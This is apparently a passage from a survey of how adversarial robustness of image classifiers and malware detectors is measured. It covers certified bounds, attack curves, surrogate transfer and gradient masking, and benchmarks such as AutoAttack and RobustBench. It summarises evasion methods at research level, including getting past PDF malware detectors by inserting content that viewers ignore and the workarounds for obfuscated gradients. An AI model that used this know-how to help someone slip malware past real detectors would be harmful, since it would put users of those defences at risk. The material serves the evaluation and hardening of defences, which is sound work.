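Attacks can only show that a perturbation exists. To guarantee that there is none, a tester needs a lower bound on d(x). *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that, for a linear classifier, the smallest max-norm change that reaches the threshold is exactly the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 100 pixels, that is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

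For neural networks, exact answers take much more computing. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a formal verification program to find provably smallest perturbations and compared them with those an attack had found. The evaluation covered small networks and ten images of handwritten digits.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a lower bound that works for large networks. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

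R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius greater than r. Plotted against r, it lies on or below the worst-case curve. If an image has a guaranteed radius of 0.6 and an attack succeeds at a distance of 1.0, the classifier is safe on that image below 0.6 and can be fooled at 1.0 and above, but whether it can be fooled between those distances is unknown. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

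Certified curves also depend on the tester's sample size and noise level. The tester estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, with a small chance of overestimating it. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The curve therefore drops to zero there, even if the classifier is robust at much larger radii. More noise extends the curve but makes the images harder to recognise, so a classifier with more noise usually has lower certified accuracy at small radii.

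Monotonic malware detectors, like those in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), can be certified without noise. Their certified curve against added features is a flat line at the clean detection rate, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can remove features.

### Inheritance or rediscovery

Biggio and Roli argue that research on deep networks independently rediscovered much that adversarial machine learning already knew. They describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as a parallel discovery from different starting points, and add that Goodfellow explained the difference the same way in a talk. They are not neutral, since both co-wrote the earlier of the two papers on these attacks.

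The publication record supports them on several points. Goodfellow and colleagues cite no work on spam filters, malware detection or security evaluation. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics, and to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards. Six years after the PDF curves, Göpfert and colleagues proposed the curve as a better alternative to measuring robustness at single points, and they cite neither those earlier curves nor the security evaluation framework.

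The missing citations show that these researchers did not openly build on the earlier work, but they may still have known about it. Szegedy and colleagues' paper did not rediscover the security evaluation curve, because it reported average distances and had no such curve.

The documented links are mainly through the work of the group at the University of Cagliari. The 2013 paper credits Biggio, Fumera and Roli's framework for the idea of raising the attacker's strength step by step, and takes its digit task from Globerson and Roweis. Melis and colleagues later credited both the framework and the 2013 attack when they drew the iCub curves. By 2026, Scionis and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli, were using deep learning's notation and standard benchmark classifiers.

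### From effort to visibility

The horizontal axis means something different in the two plots, although they look alike. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the distance should reflect how much effort it takes to change a sample or how much the attacker loses by changing it, such as the damage to a spammer's message. In research on images, epsilon instead stands for a change too small to matter to a person.

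Researchers have justified epsilon in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from the precision of the data. Digital images often store 256 levels per pixel, so a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than one level. Their ImageNet example used an epsilon of about one level, but their epsilon of 0.25 for digits is about 64 levels. They defended the larger value by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to capture similarity as people perceive it, and called for better measures than the max-norm.

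The curve for images has a natural end that a spam curve lacks. If an attacker can change each pixel by half its range, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Well before that, some images may become ambiguous, so an error on them is not clearly the classifier's fault. Mądry and colleagues thought that changes at a Euclidean distance of 4.5 could confuse even a person, though their digit classifier was still quite accurate there.

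Attackers also don't always need to hide their changes. Melis and colleagues fooled iCub's vision system by altering only the pixels on a detergent bottle's label. The changes were easier to see, but an attacker could print them on a sticker. A limit on the sticker's area would describe that attacker's budget better than a limit on visibility.

The choice of distance can change the shape of the curve as well as its scale. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, switching between the usual distances only stretches or compresses the horizontal axis. They also constructed a classifier with a curved boundary and placed every data point at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from that boundary. Its accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero at a single epsilon when epsilon limits the Euclidean distance, but falls in several steps when epsilon limits the largest change to any one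 feature, because the points then lie at different distances from the boundary. Neither distance matches human vision, because how easily a person notices a change depends on where it is in the image.

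## Why a measured curve depends on the attack that draws it

An attack may miss the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a measured curve lies on or above the worst-case curve. A successful attack shows that an error exists, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with these settings, didn't find one. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier on some image has size 0.04, but the attack finds only one of size 0.08. At an epsilon of 0.05, the image counts as correctly classified on the measured curve but not on the worst-case curve.

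An attack can make a classifier look worse than it is only if the attack breaks the limits set on the attacker, for instance by using feature vectors that no working program could have.

A search that finds no failures may be weak evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

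### A detector that seemed immune

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presents a PDF detector that only 0.025 percent of malicious files could evade. Its features describe how the objects in a PDF are nested. In ordinary cross-validation, a nonlinear SVM using these features caught 99.9 percent of malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.01 percent of harmless ones.

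Šrndić and Laskov then simulated an attacker who knew the whole classifier but could only add content to a file. The strongest strategy they could think of got one file in 4,000 past the nonlinear SVM. A security evaluation curve drawn with this attack would have been almost flat. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation for this robustness, but suspected that the SVM's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

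Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. They argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. An attacker doesn't have to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which features to change. The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published later in 2013 evaded nonlinear SVMs that detect malicious PDF files by their keywords. Šrndić and Laskov themselves used the same attack on another nonlinear PDF detector a year later. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, EvadeML usually evaded SL2013, which is Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 detector.

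In their 2013 paper, Šrndić and Laskov also retrained the detector every week on files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. In one week, the detector missed all 1,842 files in a group with identical structure but caught 2,595 files whose structure differed only by 11 extra elements. Removing those elements would therefore have evaded the detector, but the simulated attacker was not allowed to remove anything.

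### One classifier, several curves

A tester can simulate attackers with different amounts of knowledge, and each gives a different curve for the same classifier. An attacker with full knowledge follows the classifier's gradient. One with partial knowledge attacks a substitute classifier (a surrogate model) and hopes the results also fool the target. An attacker who can only send queries might use the Boundary Attack. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the error. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the Boundary Attack often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

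If every attacker used the best possible strategy, the full-knowledge curve would be the lowest, because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore some of it. Demontis and colleagues used this curve as the reference for their other simulated attacks on Android malware detectors. The gap between the full-knowledge and surrogate curves shows how much keeping the classifier secret protects the defender. That protection may not last. Šrndić and Laskov pointed out that if their detector ran on users' computers, attackers could extract the model from the installed files.

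In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) found that secrecy did little to protect PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. They attacked it by inserting content that PDF viewers ignore. The attacker knew many of the 202 features, and could freely change about a sixth of them and increase another sixth. Even without PDFrate's training data or details of its learning algorithm, the attack lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100 percent to about 33 percent. When the attacker knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell only a little further, to about 28 percent.

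PDFrate's developers proposed adding samples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this works against exactly that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10 percent against a different attack. A curve drawn with the expected attack would have made the defence look strong. For the same reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing a classifier only with the attack used to train it.

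### Transferring attacks from a surrogate

A sample changed just enough to fool the surrogate may fail against the real classifier, so an attacker with a surrogate should use the full perturbation budget. A maximum-confidence attack does this by pushing the sample as far into the wrong class as that budget allows.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much of an attack's effect carries over. Suppose the target's score changes roughly linearly near the input, and the attacker moves a Euclidean distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's score for the correct class then falls by

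ε × G × cos θ,

where G is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full knowledge, θ is 0 and the cosine is 1.

Suppose the target and the surrogate both give an image a score of 0.5 and have gradients of length 4, and the angle θ between the gradients has a cosine of 0.5. An attacker with full knowledge must move the image a distance of 0.5/4 = 0.125 to bring the target's score to 0. A minimum-norm attack on the surrogate also stops at 0.125, where the target's score is still 0.25, so the attack fails. A maximum-confidence attack with an epsilon of 0.3 lowers the target's score by 0.6, to −0.1, and succeeds.

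If both classifiers are linear, the angle is the same for every input. As long as no pixel reaches its limit, the maximum-confidence surrogate curve is then the full-knowledge curve stretched horizontally by 1/cos θ, here a factor of two. A tester who uses minimum-norm samples from the surrogate would get an even higher curve and might wrongly conclude that attacks hardly transfer.

The choice of surrogate also affects the curve. In experiments on handwritten 8s and 9s, the researchers trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, without sending any queries to the target. Across several types of classifier, simpler versions typically made better surrogates than more complex ones. The score function of a complex model can have many irregularities that depend on its training data, and an attack may exploit one that the target doesn't share. A tester who uses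 a poor surrogate therefore overestimates the target's robustness to transferred attacks.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Full knowledge of a classifier doesn't help a gradient attack if the gradient doesn't show which changes would fool it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the image. Larger changes that the attack didn't try may still fool the classifier easily. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it also explains why neural networks looked so robust in Biggio and colleagues' first PDF curves.

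Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They found three causes and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the whole classifier as normal, but calculates the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
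- Some defences change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences process the image repeatedly, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit as it passes through all the repetitions. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid differentiating through them.

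Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The developers of these defences had claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that stayed within the limits the developers had chosen, and these reduced accuracy to 0 percent for four of the seven and to 5, 9 and 55 percent for the others.

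Mądry and colleagues' training method was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The new study measured an accuracy of 47 percent for it on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8 percent that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their classifier at nearly the same epsilon. Agreement between developers and independent attackers is much better evidence than a high figure from the developers alone. But independent tests are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* estimates that one paper retests existing defences for every ten that propose new ones.

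### Three checks on a curve

Many faulty attacks leave signs in the curve itself, so a tester can sometimes notice them without knowing the right answer.

Accuracy should not rise with epsilon, because a larger budget also allows every smaller change. If accuracy rises, the attack missed perturbations at the larger epsilon that it had found at the smaller one. Its steps may be the wrong size for the larger range, or it may be optimizing the wrong objective, as in the iCub test where the attack ignored the rejection rule. A long flat stretch is also suspicious, because a much larger budget should normally cause many more errors.

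Accuracy must reach zero when epsilon has no limit, because an attacker who can change an image by any amount can replace it with a picture of something else. An attack that still fails is missing errors that must exist, and it has probably missed others at small epsilons. Some results are impossible even at a limited epsilon. On the MNIST handwritten digits, for example, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median robustness of 9 or more.

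This second check assumes that the attacker can turn any input into any other, so it does not apply to an attacker who can only add features to malware. Against such an attacker, a monotonic detector's flat curve is correct at any attack strength.

Accuracy must also stop falling as the attack takes more steps. If 200 steps cause more errors than 100, the search was not finished at 100 and may not be finished at 200 either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. With a max-norm epsilon of 8/255 on photographs, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence required a million. Attacks that rely only on queries often need more than 100,000 queries.

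Comparing attacks is another way to check that they work. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that relies only on queries or random perturbations. If the attack that should do better does worse, it is probably stuck or the gradient is misleading.

A curve that passes every check can still be far too high. The checks detect an attack that gives inconsistent results or performs worse than a simpler one, but an attack can fail consistently at every epsilon. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize researchers for treating five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test for gradient obfuscation. They studied defences that add random noise to the network, and argue that the signs miss some cases.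 Athalye and colleagues had also written that the signs might not cover all cases.

### Computation as a second budget

Every attack has limits on both its perturbation and its computation, such as the number of gradient steps or queries. Accuracy depends on both limits, but an ordinary curve varies only the perturbation limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the perturbation limit fixed. In its example, one defence falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100. The paper considers the second more resistant, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

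Whether this extra resistance matters depends on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. If the attacker has a copy of the classifier, the number of steps mostly measures how thoroughly the tester has searched. The number of queries matters more when the attacker has to use a live service, because the operator can charge for queries, limit them or notice them.

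Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much stopping an attack's search too early can distort a robustness measurement. They took 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognise 100 kinds of object. They then attacked each classifier using projected gradient descent at a Euclidean epsilon of 0.25, with 10 steps and with 200, and measured the share of initially correct images that stayed correct.

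The survival rate of images on the ViT-B/16 encoder was 60.1 percent under a 10-step attack but only 8.4 percent under a 200-step attack. The rate for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by just 2.0 percentage points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The survival rate under 10 steps did not predict the size of the loss, as the rank correlation between them was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship. A tester therefore can't correct a 10-step result by subtracting a typical loss. The 200-step attack took 41 hours of GPU time for the whole pool, compared with about two for the 10-step attack.

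Huang and colleagues found a better predictor, the drift, in the data that the short test already collects. They start with an image's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. They use the gradient to calculate L, the largest drop in the margin that a linear approximation predicts within epsilon. They then measure the actual drop after one step and after 10 steps. The drift is the 10-step drop minus the one-step drop, divided by L.

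For example, suppose an image has a margin of 3.0 and L is 2.0. One step lowers the margin by 1.2 and 10 steps lower it by 2.6. The image survives with a margin of 0.4, and its drift is (2.6 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.7. Suppose another image also ends with a margin of 0.4 but has a drift of 0. Both count as survivors in the short test, but the first is more likely to fail under a longer attack, because the steps after the first lowered its margin further.

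The median drift of each encoder's images had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss between 10 and 200 steps. If a tester could retest only 11 encoders, the 11 with the highest drift would all be among the 17 fragile ones. The 11 with the best survival rate would include five fragile ones, about as many as a random choice.

Most of these encoders were not trained to resist attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested four that were, and none of them did worse at 200 steps than at 10. A short attack may therefore be enough for some robust classifiers, but the tester has to run a longer one to find out. Even 200 steps were sometimes too few. In a test of five encoders, 500 steps broke 28 percent of the images in the most fragile group that had survived 200 steps. In that group, the first step did much less damage than the linear prediction, and later steps did much more than the first.

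### The attack frontier

No attack is best on every input, so testers can improve a curve by running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input. The resulting curve is the attack frontier, introduced in *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares gradient-based attacks. For a fair comparison, the benchmark gives every attack the same number of queries, counting each calculation of the classifier's output or of a gradient as a query.

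The benchmark then scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. The area under an attack's curve, up to the epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero, is smaller for stronger attacks. Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) and write it as

AOI = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area for the frontier),

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero. The product ρ(0) × ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. An attack that always fails therefore has an AOI of 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere has an AOI of 1.

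Suppose two attacks find the following distances on five images, the first of which the classifier already gets wrong.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.80 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 1.00 |

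The frontier reaches zero at 0.10, so each area is the average distance in its row, with the 0.12 counted as 0.10. An attack that never succeeds would have an area of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so attack A has an AOI of (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.08 − 0.04) = 0.75.

At an epsilon of 0.03, each attack alone leaves the classifier 60 percent accurate. Together they reduce its accuracy to 40 percent, because only A succeeds on image 3 and only B succeeds on image 2. A tester who runs several attacks but reports only the lowest accuracy from any single one would report 60 percent.

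*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the benchmark's results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Only a few attacks came consistently close to the frontier. The same attack could also perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. Two testers who report using APGD could therefore draw very different curves for the same classifier.

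Scionis and colleagues use the AOI to choose a combination of attacks that comes close to the frontier without running the whole pool. They start with no attacks, then repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per query. For Euclidean perturbations, a combination using 4,000 queries per image did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 classifiers set aside for testing.

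The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on image 4 has size 0.04, and a third attack finds it. The frontier's accuracy at an epsilon of 0.05 then drops from 40 to 20 percent. The AOI of attack A falls from 0.75 to 0.68 and that of B from 0.80 to 0.73, although neither attack has changed. A high AOI shows that an attack is about as good as the best in the pool, but even the best may be poor.

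This matters most for new kinds of defence. Every attack in the benchmark relies on gradients, so a defence that masks them could defeat the whole pool. The frontier would then be far too high, but the best attacks in the pool would still score close to 1. Athalye and colleagues broke the ICLR defences by studying how each one worked and adapting their attacks to it. A fixed pool can't include attacks adapted to a defence that doesn't exist yet.

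## What is lost when the curve is reduced to one budget

One run of AutoAttack measures a classifier's accuracy at a single epsilon. Papers on image classifiers often report only that figure and the clean accuracy, which are two points on the security evaluation curve.

### How 8/255 became the standard

The usual max-norm epsilons are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An epsilon of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight of its 256 levels. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 in 2017. Other researchers then tested new attacks on that classifier, which gave them a reason to keep its epsilon.

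*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this habit into a public ranking. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. RobustBench uses a max-norm budget of 8/255 and a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and a max-norm budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, reasoning that changes this small should not alter an image's true class.

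The maintainers test submitted classifiers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed:

1. Projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and maximizes the usual training error.
2. The same method with a different objective, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class.
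4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

These attacks need no tuning, so different testers should get nearly the same figure for the same classifier. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to an unusual defence. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization for each input.

AutoAttack can still be too weak for a classifier that meets these conditions. The developers of one defence reported 52.4 percent accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5 percent. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks finish. The maintainers of RobustBench also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and publish the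 lowest accuracy any attack has found.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 robust classifiers on the four fixed-budget leaderboards, 98 of them on the main CIFAR-10 list. None of the CIFAR-10 entries dates from after 2024. As of September 2025, the benchmark's code had last changed in March of that year, according to the *robustbench* record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Researchers still cite the rankings, as in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which leaves out the FAB attack, tests on a quarter of the images, and reports accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

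The top networks on the CIFAR-10 list are so close that the choice of attack can decide which ranks first. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. In Ecosyste.ms's copy of the ranking, MeanSparse has 73.10 percent and is second to a network with 73.71 percent. That copy appears to list the lowest accuracy found by any attack, so another attack probably lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two points and moved it to second place.

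Bunzel objects that the two published points leave out the alternative, an ordinary classifier without a defence. MeanSparse has a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent, against 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Suppose that at 8/255 the ordinary classifier gets every image wrong and MeanSparse gets 73.1 percent right. As with C1 and C2, the better choice then depends on how common attacks are. MeanSparse has the higher overall accuracy only if more than about 7.5 percent of images come from attackers who use the full budget. Part of the gap in clean accuracy is due to network design. The robust classifiers on this list trail the best ordinary classifier by 12.0 points on average, but ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design by only 7.6.

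### Rankings that depend on epsilon

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one epsilon, five for a few, and five for the full range. Of the five that covered the full range, three studied randomized smoothing, which gives the full curve automatically because it produces a radius for every image, and a fourth derived a theoretical bound. The fifth was the only one to measure a full curve by attacking a classifier that did not rely on randomness.

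Risse and colleagues then attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. KW, named after Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, trains a network to minimize an upper bound on its worst-case error instead of training it on attacked images. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty for images that lie close to a decision boundary, and MMR-UNIV applies such a penalty for two distances at once. The table shows the share of test images that each network misclassified.

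| Max-norm epsilon | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. If the errors rise linearly between 1/255 and 4/255, its curve crosses KW's at about 2/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 normally use epsilons in this range, so a researcher could have picked any of the three without raising suspicion.

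Curves naturally cross like this when classifiers rely on different features. Göpfert and colleagues plotted curves for an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95 percent of the time, while each of 1,000 weak features is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the correct class. One classifier averages the weak features and the other uses only the strong one.

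| Max-norm epsilon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 94.3% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The averaging classifier is more accurate until epsilon reaches about 0.05. At 0.2, the attacker can reverse the sign of the average for almost every input, although most of the individual weak features keep their sign. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature until epsilon reaches 1.

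Risse and colleagues also proved that two curves can switch order any number of times. For any two finite lists of epsilons with no value in common, there exist a data set and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every epsilon on one list and the second has the lower error at every epsilon on the other. The restriction to finite lists doesn't matter in practice, because a tester can only test finitely many epsilons.

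The construction needs only points on a line. Suppose the first list is 1 and 3, and the second is 2 and 4. Classifier L has its boundary at 0 and classifier R has its boundary at 10. Each assigns points to the left of its boundary to class A and points to the right to class B. Two A points are at −1.5 and two are at −3.5. One B point is at 10.5 and two are at 12.5. Both classifiers classify all seven points correctly.

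An attacker with a small epsilon can push only the A points across L's boundary and only the B points across R's. We can therefore place the A points to shape L's curve and the B points to shape R's independently.

| Epsilon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of L | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors of R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

L is better at 1 and 3, and R is better at 2 and 4. Longer lists only need more points. The theorem shows that measuring a few epsilons can never rule out a reversal between or beyond them, but it doesn't show how common reversals are among real classifiers.

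### Overfitting to the training epsilon

Training at one epsilon does not optimize a classifier against larger perturbations. It can achieve a low error at that epsilon by moving the decision boundaries until most images are just over that distance from them. This seems to have happened with Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, whose accuracy dropped sharply just above its training epsilon of 0.3.

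Risse and colleagues saw a milder version in two networks that others had trained with MMR + AT at an epsilon of 0.1, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing. Both networks' error curves change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues say only that this could be a sign of overfitting, and they don't report the same change for their networks trained on traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

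If a classifier has overfit to its training epsilon, a benchmark that uses the same epsilon measures it at the one budget where it looks best. Plotting the curve doesn't prevent overfitting, but it makes it visible. A designer can get some protection with less computation by testing at one extra epsilon, say one and a half times the training value.

### How much real rankings change

Scionis and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on larger networks. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and ten defended ImageNet classifiers at ten budgets. One was the standard budget, and they chose the other nine from the distances at which attacks had succeeded, so the ten budgets covered most of the curve.

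With Euclidean distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking over these budgets. With the max-norm, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two. Yet Scionis and colleagues observed just one max-norm case in which two classifiers changed order only beyond the standard budget.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from counting reversals over different budget ranges. Each swap between neighbours in a ranking moves two classifiers by one place, so ten classifiers can each move by at least two places only if there are at least ten swaps. If only one pair reverses above 4/255, nearly all the other reversals must happen below it. That is plausible, because the ranking at very small budgets is close to the ranking by clean accuracy, and defences usually reduce clean accuracy.

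A change of rank can also reflect a tiny difference in accuracy. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per classifier, and the top three ImageNet classifiers scored 53.9, 53.8 and 53.0 percent at the standard budget, so the first two differ by one image.

But the count of one is probably too low. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers, C6 has lower clean accuracy than C4 (88.7 against 92.2 percent on RobustBench) and lower accuracy at 8/255 (66.5 against 67.8 percent), yet the area under its curve is about 5 percent larger. If C6 never overtook C4 beyond 8/255, it would have to average about three points ahead between 0 and 8/255 to have that much more area, even though it is behind at both ends. The curves therefore almost certainly cross beyond 8/255, and a designer who expects larger perturbations should prefer C6 even though it is lower on the leaderboard.

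### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, so that nobody has to choose an epsilon. They compare each defence with a defence frontier, the counterpart of the attack frontier. For each image, it takes the largest of the distances that the different classifiers withstood. It is the curve of an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best real classifier on that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

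DOI = area under the classifier's curve / area under the defence frontier.

A DOI of 1 would mean that no other classifier in the pool was more robust on any image.

Since the area under a complete curve equals the average smallest perturbation, the DOI is that average divided by a number that is the same for the whole pool. Ranking by DOI therefore gives the same order as ranking by this average, which Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013.

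The DOI therefore loses the same information. The earlier pair of classifiers had very different curves on five images but the same average distance, 0.036. The distances on their defence frontier are 0, 0.045, 0.045, 0.045 and 0.10, which average 0.047, so both classifiers have a DOI of 0.77.

The score also depends on which classifiers are in the pool. If a third classifier withstands a perturbation of 0.145 on the fourth image, the frontier's average rises to 0.067 and the DOI of the first two falls to 0.54. Their order can't change, because both are divided by the same number, but comparing DOIs from different pools means little. Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool for this reason.

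The ranking can also depend on where the area ends. The DOI measures the area up to the epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero, which is why C6 ranks first under the max-norm, with 87.7 percent against 83.8 percent for C4. If the area stopped at 8/255, C4 would probably be ahead of C6.

Large budgets may also allow changes that turn an image into something else. Risse and colleagues measured how far apart images with different labels are. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair has a max-norm distance of 0.27, or about 69/255. With a budget of half that distance, an attacker can turn both images into the same picture, so no classifier can be right about both. On a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, so a budget of about 9/255 is enough. People may find an image ambiguous long before it reaches the next labelled example, so these distances only give an upper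 limit on a sensible epsilon. An area under the curve that extends past the sensible range rewards classifiers for keeping labels that may no longer be right.

The index does have one practical advantage, since its scores hardly changed when Scionis and colleagues raised the number of queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000. The ranking stayed the same in six of eight combinations of data set and distance.

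Rankings still depend on the choice of distance. C6 is first of 20 under the max-norm but 16th under the Euclidean distance. C8, trained to resist changes whose sum over all pixels is limited, is first under the Euclidean distance and 16th under the max-norm. Even linear classifiers can change order. Göpfert and colleagues showed that switching distances only stretches a linear classifier's curve, but Risse and colleagues point out that each curve stretches by its own factor, so two curves can cross under one distance and not under another.

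### What one shared budget is good for

A shared epsilon makes results comparable across research groups. Before RobustBench, a reader often had to compare one paper's accuracy at 4/255 with another's at 8/255, under different attacks. Croce and colleagues could show that many published figures were much too high only because they tested every model the same way. A leaderboard of full curves under one fixed set of attacks would also make results comparable, so comparability is a reason for a common standard more than for a single budget.

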